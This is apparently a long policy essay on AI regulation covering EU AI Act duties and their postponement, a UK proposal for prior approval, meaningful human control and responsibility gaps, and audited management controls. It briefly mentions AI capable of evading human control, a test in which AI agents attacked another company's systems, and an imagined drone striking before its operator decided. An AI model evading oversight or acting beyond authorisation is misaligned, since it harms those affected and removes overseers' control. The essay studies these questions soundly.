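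The company then prepares technical documentation, instructions for employers and a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and dealing with faults). Article 14 also requires it to design the program so that people can oversee it. If it built the program on another firm's language model, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Without such an agreement, a small company may have little idea how the model underneath its product behaves.

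The next step is the conformity assessment, the Act's closest equivalent to approval. For hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment alone. The provider checks that its quality management system, documentation and program design meet the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that they do, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the program in the EU database. Some biometric systems, and products such as many medical devices, need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has designated to test products. Malgieri and Pasquale's licence would require the hiring company to submit its evidence to an agency, whereas under the Act an official might never read that evidence unless something prompts an inquiry.

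Self-assessment is stricter than it sounds because a company can face penalties for a false declaration. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. How well these penalties deter companies depends on how often the authorities check.

Once an employer starts using the program, the program must automatically record events that help people trace how it worked. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The employer must also follow the instructions, monitor the program's performance and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. If the decision significantly affects an applicant, they can ask the employer to explain the program's role. These duties respond fairly directly to the worry that victims won't know AI was involved.

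The provider must keep collecting and analysing data on the program's performance after sale, under a plan included in its technical documentation. Suppose after eight months it discovers that the program has been rejecting women illegally. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify even if nobody is physically injured. The provider must report the incident once it has established that its program caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and generally within 15 days of learning about it. It must also investigate and correct the fault. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

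The report would normally go to the national authority, but if one company had developed both the hiring program and the general-purpose model it runs on, the report would go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. The amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the providers of most such systems. The change puts expertise about models in one place. If a national authority suspects one of these companies of breaking the law, it can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

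### The postponed timetable

The duties for hiring software were due to apply from August 2026. Six days before they would have started, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The new timetable follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight bans, including those on social scoring and on recognising emotions at work |
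| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply |
| December 2, 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

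In December 2026, a company cannot sell European employers a tool that infers workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. It can still sell them the CV-ranking program without any of the checks described above, though data protection and discrimination law apply.

The European Union explained in the regulation's preamble that technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems were all late, which had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The standards matter because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed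 deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. This is largely right for the hiring company. It will have 16 more months and perhaps some simpler paperwork, but it will face almost the same duties at the end.

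The charge is less fair to the regulation as a whole. The regulation also adds the ninth ban, strengthens the AI Office, and lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate other product laws. It narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience or to optimise performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Defenders of the Act can also argue that companies needed more time, because they can't comply efficiently with standards that don't exist. This defence depends on the standards being published. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could leave the hiring company only three months to use them.

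A supporter of supervision could also conclude, contrary to Raposo, that the EU should have kept the original date so that applicants were left unprotected for less time. The delay also leaves both sides without evidence, because the main high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone. Nobody knows whether those duties prevent harm or how much useful software they will keep off the market.

### The British proposal for prior approval

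The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining whether existing British law was enough. The committee, which has members from both houses of Parliament and several parties, received over 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. Its report of September 14, 2026, concluded that gaps in the law can leave people harmed by AI without redress. Its concerns included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

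The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that British law applies mainly when an organisation uses a system, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers. Regulators can't test a system before release or block its release if they think the risks are unacceptable. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but developers work with it voluntarily and it has no statutory power.

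The committee wants an AI bill that imposes heavier duties for riskier systems. Developers, suppliers and users would have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. A single independent regulator would monitor harms, take complaints and punish breaches. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that systems posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. The committee would also ban some systems outright, including very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, for instance through "the capacity to evade effective human control".

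Prior approval would take Britain further than the EU has gone. The committee regards the AI Act as a useful starting point for defining due diligence, but under that Act the company with the CV-ranking program approves its own product. If approval in Britain means a decision by the regulator, someone outside the company would have to read its evidence and agree. The committee didn't draft a bill, and much depends on how many systems it would cover. Approving every hiring tool would require a large agency, while approving only police facial recognition and similar uses would require a much smaller one.

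In *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the Open Rights Group published on December 1, campaigners and academics complained that the government had been given two months to reply but had not done so by the November 14 deadline. Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but they have not introduced a dedicated AI bill. A second parliamentary committee has also put pressure on the government. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on November 18, lists evidence of safety before release and a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British regulation.

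### Cost, expertise and large firms

The most common objection to duties of this kind is that they cost too much. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure comes to about €20 per customer for a company with 2,000 customers, which is trivial, but about €2,000 per customer for a company with 20, which could decide whether the product is worth selling. Estimates like this may also understate the burden on a new company that has no quality management system to build on.

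Critics also expect approval to protect large firms from competition, because a fixed cost hurts small firms most and a company that already has a licence benefits when rivals struggle to get one. Malgieri and Pasquale mention that some leading AI developers have called for licensing, which a sceptic might take as evidence for this objection.

Defenders reply that the law can adjust its demands to a company's size. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies. The omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, document their systems on a simplified form. It also gives them priority access to any EU-level "sandbox", in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before release. But relief for small firms has a limit, because being wrongly rejected by a program is no less harmful to an applicant when the company behind it is small.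 The amended Act therefore requires the same rigour and level of protection whatever the provider's size.

The Joint Committee's complaint about liability offers a better reply. Without duties on developers, much of the cost of dealing with a faulty system falls on the employers, schools and local councils that use it. Many of these are smaller than the company that made it. Requiring one developer to test a program once could easily be cheaper than leaving 500 employers to investigate it separately, although the developer can't test every way they might use it.

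Regulators' lack of expertise is a harder problem. Computer Weekly reported that the British regulators who gave evidence to the Joint Committee have no power to approve or refuse new AI products. The committee also heard concerns about whether regulation could keep up with the technology. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to the pharmaceutical industry, which also does great good and can do great damage, and said that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. The comparison shows that a state can build this kind of expertise, though not necessarily quickly, since medicines regulators have had decades to learn what good evidence looks like.

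Licensing partly eases the problem because the developer has to produce the evidence and the regulator only has to judge it. Fees can also pay for some of the regulator's staff. In the EU, a provider that needs an outside assessment from the AI Office pays for it, and the AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. But judging evidence also takes skill, and a regulator without enough of it may approve any system with convincing paperwork or refuse any that is unfamiliar. Shavell's test of who knows more about the risk therefore still counts against approval when the regulator lacks that skill.

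Kretschmer and colleagues see a more basic problem than staffing. Product safety law starts with particular harms and works out which precautions would prevent them, an approach they think suits a product like a toaster better than a technology with so many uses. Drift adds to the problem, because retraining a system can cost its developer more than the developer gains. They would rely mainly on liability, divided between developers and deployers according to where the fault arose. They expect this to make firms learn what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach.

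This objection is stronger for some systems than for others. A hiring program has one main use, and discrimination law already defines much of the harm a regulator should look for, so officials could write a reasonable test for it now. A general-purpose model might draft letters for one customer and control industrial equipment for another, so an agency that had to approve it would be guessing about most of its uses. The AI Act deals with this partly by attaching its high-risk duties to uses such as hiring and placing separate duties on the companies that make the models. The company behind the CV-ranking program is then responsible for a product even though it may not have built the most important component and cannot fully inspect it, even with the written agreement the Act requires.

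## The view that a person must be able to understand, override and stop the system

Approval before release cannot cover every case a system will handle afterwards. A hiring program that passed all its tests may still reject a good applicant for a reason nobody thought to test. The third position therefore relies on a person who is present while the system runs, understands it well enough to notice a mistake, and can overrule it or switch it off.

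Supporters expect a competent person to catch the machine's errors, which experiments can test. They also argue on moral grounds that a human being should answer for a serious decision about another human being, because a machine can't. The moral argument would still apply if people turned out to be poor at catching errors. It did much to shape the debate about autonomous weapons, where this position took its present form.

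### From weapons to civilian AI

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the international law scholar Lena Trabucco traces it to a report the group published in 2013. The report listed three elements. People who plan or launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system has suggested a particular target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

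The legal scholar Masoud Zamani points out in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025; LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems) that the group used the phrase in two ways. It asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which sounds like a standard of conduct. It then asked the government not to develop weapons that could attack without such control, which makes the phrase a test of which weapons to ban. This ambiguity probably helped the phrase spread, since governments that disagreed about a ban could all support control. By May 2014 it was a standard term in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

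In 2016, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave diplomats at those talks a fuller account in a briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, isn't in control in any substantial sense. The second premise makes the idea more demanding than a rule that a human must approve each attack.

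Roff and Moyes then describe what gives people control over technology in general. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate. Somebody must be able to intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable. They allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and where a system works faster than people can, they allow another machine or process to intervene.

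Everything in this list also applies beyond weapons. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite the philosopher Linda Eggert's discussion of three problems with human control over lethal AI, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility, and see the same problems in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. But responsibility is harder to assign in civilian life. An army's chain of command assigns responsibility for an attack, while a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool shares responsibility with a doctor, a software company and perhaps the company that built the underlying model.

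### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could have known how it would behave and had some control over it. So we blame the operator for ignoring the manual, or the manufacturer for building the machine badly. This doesn't work for a learning machine, because its manufacturer can't fully predict what it will do and its operator didn't choose its rules. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be blamed.

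Suppose a bank's lending program keeps learning from repayment records and begins to refuse people who have moved house twice in a year. The loan officers didn't choose this rule, and the developer never saw the records it came from. An applicant with a good income is refused and loses the house they hoped to buy. Everyone involved can truthfully say that they didn't know about the rule and didn't want it.

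One reply is that we can blame the bank, because it chose to let a program rewrite its own lending criteria unsupervised. This is often right, and it probably closes many supposed gaps in responsibility. It works less well if the bank took every precaution that experts recommended at the time. A legislature could still make the bank or the developer pay through strict liability, but although the applicant would be compensated, there would still be nobody who had understood the decision and could answer for it. How serious that loss is depends on what one wants from responsibility, and it matters more when a machine has killed someone than when it has mispriced a loan.

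### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to close the gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for actions that come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from individuals to arrangements of people, machines and organisations, and arrived at the conditions of tracking and tracing.

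Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. The number of devices or layers of software between the person and the effect doesn't matter. Designers still have to decide whose reasons should prevail when they conflict, as when a driver may want to arrive quickly and a pedestrian may want to cross safely.

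Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects because of their role. If the developer understands the model but thinks only the hospital is answerable, and the doctor accepts responsibility but does not know how the model fails, neither meets both conditions.

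An imagined case from Trabucco's Modern War Institute article shows how both conditions can fail while a person is on duty. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests authorisation from its operators to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, one second before the end of what it has classed as optimal conditions. The strike kills six noncombatants.

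Suppose the drone also had a working stop button that the operator could have pressed at any moment. The operator's doubts were a reason to wait, but the drone would have fired in the same way whether the operator was doubtful, convinced or asleep. Only pressing the button would have made a difference, and fifteen seconds wasn't long enough to find out whether to press it, so tracking fails. Suppose also that the operator didn't know the drone would treat silence as consent, the officer who planned the mission assumed an operator would always decide, and the engineers thought everything after delivery was the army's responsibility. Tracing then fails too, because nobody both understood the drone and accepted responsibility for what it might do.

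An automated insulin pump is nearly the opposite case. Its user, who has type 1 diabetes, is asleep, and nobody else is watching. The pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose within limits that the user and a doctor have set, giving less insulin when glucose falls and more when it rises. The user and doctor both want this, for reasons they could explain, so the pump tracks those reasons. The doctor knows how the pump behaves when a sensor fails, chose the settings for this patient and accepts responsibility for them, which satisfies tracing. Whether the pump satisfies tracking is arguable, because it responds only to reasons that show up in a glucose reading. The user may have drunk alcohol that evening, which can cause a dangerous fall in glucose hours later, and the pump can't prepare for that unless somebody enters that information.

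If this account is right, a stop button is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar view from engineering in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). He argues that control depends on what information the responsible person receives, how much time they have, whether they understand how the system can fail, and whether the organisation's rules allow them to intervene. He also says that an override gives little assurance if staff don't understand it or their managers discourage them from using it.

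This is awkward for lawmakers, because an inspector can easily see whether a machine has a stop button, but testing for tracking means trying out many situations, and testing for tracing means finding out what particular people knew. The European Union settled on something in between, a list of abilities that an overseer must have.

### Article 14, ability by ability

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Its fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer of the program in the previous section that ranks job applicants would probably be a recruiter at the company that bought it.

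The recruiter must first be able to understand the program's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter needs to know, for example, that the provider tested the program on office jobs and that its scores for nurses are less reliable, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics. Monitoring also requires earlier rankings for comparison. A recruiter who sees only today's list would struggle to notice that applicants over 50 had been ranked lower and lower for a month.

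The recruiter must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act's requirement is modest, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. A provider could meet it with a warning in the manual, or could do more, for instance by having the recruiter record an opinion of some applicants before seeing their scores.

The next requirement is the ability to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. If an applicant scores 72, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a predicted chance of success in the job, a position relative to other applicants or a measure of how closely the CV matches the advertisement. Presentation also affects judgement. Trabucco notes that an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it isn't, although the two figures mean the same thing.

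The fourth ability is to decide in any particular situation not to use the program, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can interview someone the program ranked 300th. This ability is the core of the provision, and it depends on the others, because a recruiter who does not know why the program ranked someone 300th has little reason to disagree.

Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the program's operation or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. What counts as a safe state is fairly clear for industrial machinery. For hiring software, it might mean that the program stops ranking and leaves every application in the queue for a person to read. If the program instead stopped halfway and rejected everyone it hadn't scored, pressing the button would do more harm than letting it run.

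The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. In general, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

The Lieber Institute article sets out the elements of human control that states named for a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General. Like the list in Article 14(4) of the AI Act, they include information, judgement and the power to interrupt or deactivate the system. They also include the power to limit the types of task and target, to restrict the duration, area and scale of use, and to change the system's objectives. The Act's list does not explicitly include these powers, although a provider may build limits in under other provisions. For the hiring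 program, such a limit might be that it can never reject more than half of the applicants for a job without a person reading the rest. The omission is a weakness if the Act's list has to work for AI agents, which often act too fast for live supervision.

### The duty on the employer

Article 14 applies to the provider, which does not control whom its customers put in charge. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that assigned oversight to an intern who needed a manager's permission to change a ranking would arguably break this rule, even if the program had an excellent override function. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must also suspend use and inform the provider and the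 authorities.

Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and this omission may matter more than anything in either list. A recruiter who receives 400 rankings in an eight-hour day has just over a minute for each. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but courts haven't had the chance to decide because the duties for hiring software don't apply yet.

Together, the two articles do much to satisfy the first half of the tracing condition, since they are meant to ensure that the overseer understands the system. They do less to satisfy the second half, because an employer can give someone authority over the system without that person realising that others will expect them to answer for its results. Tracking depends more on how the provider designs and tests the system than on anything the recruiter does.

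### The right to human intervention

Crick points out that the person a decision is about matters as well as the operator. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives that person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

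Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so a rejected job applicant can rely on it now. But it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer whose recruiter merely clicks "confirm" can claim that it doesn't apply. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines, where they warn companies not to fabricate human involvement. Under the guidelines, human review counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

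Courts have also begun to examine whether human reviewers have a real influence on decisions. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after the company deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

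The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. A company that sells applicant rankings may be in the same position if employers follow them closely, even when a recruiter signs every rejection letter.

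These rulings make token review a riskier way of avoiding Article 22 than the text alone suggests, but they don't establish how much review is enough. If a recruiter departs from the program's ranking three times in a thousand, the recruiter may be rubber-stamping or the program may be very good, and a court would need records of how the recruiter worked to tell which. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, so British courts will also have to decide what "meaningful" means.

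### Judgement instead of control

The most influential objection to the concept of "meaningful human control" comes from the United States. Its military directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, doesn't use the phrase and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Lieber Institute article, American officials argue that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties, because no single level of human judgement suits every setting and a computer may do some jobs better than a person. Remote control can also fail, as it frequently did for Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria.

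A person can have judgement or control without the other. The drone operator was exercising judgement when the missile left, but had too little control for that judgement to affect the outcome. Someone who fires whenever a light turns green has control but uses no judgement. The American wording fits a commander who thinks carefully about where to send a weapon and then lets it choose its own targets. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will do, which is close to what Roff and Moyes mean by predictability. The American position is therefore stronger for a weapon that targets warships in empty sea than for one that targets people in a town.

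Trabucco makes a more detailed case against Article 36's three elements. She argues that the information requirement adds nothing, because the laws of war already require an attacker to gather information. In her view, requiring a positive action for each attack removes much of the advantage of an autonomous weapon. She also argues that accountability doesn't affect how the system behaves, because it comes after the event. This last point seems incomplete. Roff and Moyes describe accountability as a process after the event that also sets expectations beforehand, and an officer who expects to answer for a weapon has a reason to find out how it fails before using it.

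She would look for control when engineers design the weapon, when planners decide where to use it, and when operators engage a target. This is sensible, since a planner who keeps an autonomous weapon out of cities may protect more civilians than any operator could. But if 200 people each have a little control, each can blame the other 199, which is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The tracing condition guards against this by requiring at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

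In *Autonomous weapon systems and responsibility gaps* (2023), the philosopher Nathan Wood objects that critics treat responsibility gaps as a problem for autonomous weapons as a class, although the class contains very different systems. If he is right, a single standard of control has the same fault. Zamani's examples support him. A munition may choose its own target and be impossible to recall, but the person who launched it is fairly easy to hold to account. Software that plans a whole campaign may leave a long gap between any human decision and the final strike, and the usual lists of the elements of meaningful human control don't make clear whether it forbids such software or only requires an off switch.

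Zamani concludes that the concept works better as a framework for legal reviews and design rules than as a test for soldiers in combat. Defenders of the concept can accept much of this. "Reasonable care" is equally vague, and courts apply it to both surgeons and lorry drivers by asking what it requires of each. But courts have had centuries of cases to work this out, and few disputes about autonomous weapons are likely to reach a judge.

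### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The UN talks have combined the two vocabularies without settling the dispute. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and said how states should ensure it. Under the draft, a human should assess the legal obligations, and limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks should keep the weapon's effects predictable. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. Even this draft didn't require that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, because it also accepted a weapon that could destroy or disable itself.

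On September 4, 2026, the experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari argues that the looser wording may cover a network whose sensors and processors change roles from moment to moment, so that nobody can say beforehand exactly what the weapon consists of. This would also make control harder to define, because an operator can hardly be expected to understand a system whose parts aren't fixed.

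States also disagreed about the text they had adopted. Türkiye said on the day of adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. At a meeting the following week to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

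The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted more. Before the final session, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the time a weapon strikes it, but a tank remains a military object. This rule would protect civilians even if no one were watching, because it relies more on limits set in advance than on an operator's intervention.

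Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report didn't reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The review conference ended on November 21 without opening negotiations. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Both oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

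The idea began with weapons but has more legal force for civilian systems. The AI Act doesn't strengthen it for weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Operators who take the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, raised a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame, although the designers had given them a misleading signal.

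A rule that requires a human overseer could create more such operators. Suppose the hiring program discriminates against women and the recruiter with 400 rankings a day doesn't notice. The provider can say it supplied an override function, and the employer can say it appointed and trained an overseer. The recruiter is the only person who visibly approved the rejections, but probably had the least power to prevent them.

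In principle, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions show why blaming the recruiter is a mistake. A recruiter who couldn't have understood the fault or acted on it in time doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, so the system was never under meaningful human control. But employers and courts don't have to reason this way, and they can easily blame whoever is named on a form as the overseer. Roff and Moyes wanted the organisations that produce a system to be accountable, as well as the person who uses it. A legislature could help by ensuring that having an overseer never reduces the provider's liability for a defect.

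*Humanwashing* extends the complaint from blame to publicity. Wilson and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it suggests safety without saying what the human does. They trace the image to remotely operated robots, where information travels from the sensors to a person and commands travel back to the machine. A system that decides on loans or benefits has no such return path. The phrase also recalls being "kept in the loop", which normally means hearing the news without having to act on it. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person controls the system when that person is only told what is happening.

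The law can reward this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim that one did. They see the same problem in the GDPR and expect most AI systems to fall outside its rules on solely automated decisions. They somewhat overstate the problem, since the SCHUFA ruling applies those rules to some systems in which a human makes the final decision, and people can ask for the personal data a company holds about them whether or not a human was involved.

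Their criticism of the metaphor doesn't refute the position. Baum and Laux's test is whether the process can produce an effective decision without the person, which gives "in the loop" a clear meaning that doesn't require a return path. Wilson and colleagues also think that people and machines can be combined well, and they ask anyone who claims a human is in the loop to say what effect that person has and what evidence there is of it. An authority enforcing Article 26 could ask the same of an employer. It could request the override records, the time spent on each case and the results of a test with planted errors. If a recruiter had approved 5,000 rankings in a year without changing one, the employer would have to show that the program's rankings were good enough to need no changes.

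## The view that firms should control their own systems and have the controls audited

The fourth position is that regulation should work mainly by checking firms' controls rather than the systems themselves. Each firm decides how to keep its systems safe, and the regulator makes sure that auditors check its controls and penalises firms that follow procedures without seriously trying to make them work. An authority that asks an employer for its override records is already using this method, since it is inspecting the employer's controls and might never examine the hiring program.

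### Why regulate the controls

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They point out that a law can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. For hiring software, a rule about action might forbid the program from reading applicants' names. A rule about results might limit the gap between the selection rates of men and women. A management-based rule would make the company look for ways its program could discriminate, write a plan to prevent them, keep records, and revise the plan when it fails.

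Rules that require specific actions work best when firms are similar, because the same precaution then suits all of them. Rules that require specific results need a result the regulator can measure. Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating how firms plan when neither condition holds, as in food safety. Inspectors can't see bacteria, and a precaution that suits an oyster packer may be useless to a sausage factory. American regulators therefore require such firms to find the points where contamination could enter, set a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether they kept to it.

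AI developers also differ from one another, and the results that worry people most are rare or hard to see. The developer has the training data, the logs and the staff who built the system, while an inspector has to ask for access to them. A developer can also rewrite its testing procedure in the same week it discovers a new kind of failure, and no legislature can change the law that quickly. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum compare this kind of regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while somebody holds the other end, and contrast it with a guardrail, which protects only people who travel along a known road.

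There is some evidence that requiring firms to plan changes what they do. Massachusetts makes factories plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in the 14 American states that had such laws with factories elsewhere, and found that the laws led to larger cuts in toxic releases. The effect lasted about six years, perhaps because the factories had by then made all the cheap improvements.

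Those improvements often saved the factories money. Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to work less well when a firm's interests and the public's diverge. A sausage maker whose customers fall ill will lose business, but a software company loses little when it wrongly rejects applicants who never find out. So the case for relying on a firm's own controls is weakest where the people it harms are least likely to find out, unless someone outside the firm can check whether the controls work.

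In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should place duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, whereas other proposals regulate each model or each use. Lawmakers often identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. This has become a weaker measure of a model's abilities because developers now improve models after the main training run and let them reason for longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies to regulate by features of the company, such as whether it spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

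A small firm would then not have these duties, even if it built its product on a powerful model. A large developer would have them before it had a product at all, which matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model and employees can misuse one. The duties would also have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, similarly planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole.

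A law can regulate a company's management without regulating the whole company. The EU AI Act does this by tying management duties to a product. It requires providers of hiring software to have a quality management system, which they assess themselves.

### The three lines

Large companies usually divide the work of control into three "lines", a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, last revised in 2020. At an AI developer, the first line is the engineers who train and run a system, who are responsible for its risks from day to day. The second line is a risk team that sets limits, advises the engineers and checks whether they stay within the limits. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

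Suppose the developer wants to test whether an agent can break into computers. The engineers build an isolated network for the test. The risk team sets the rule that no such agent may reach the internet, decides who can grant exceptions, and inspects a sample of tests. An internal auditor checks whether those inspections would catch a mistake, perhaps by secretly connecting one harmless test to the internet and seeing whether anyone notices.

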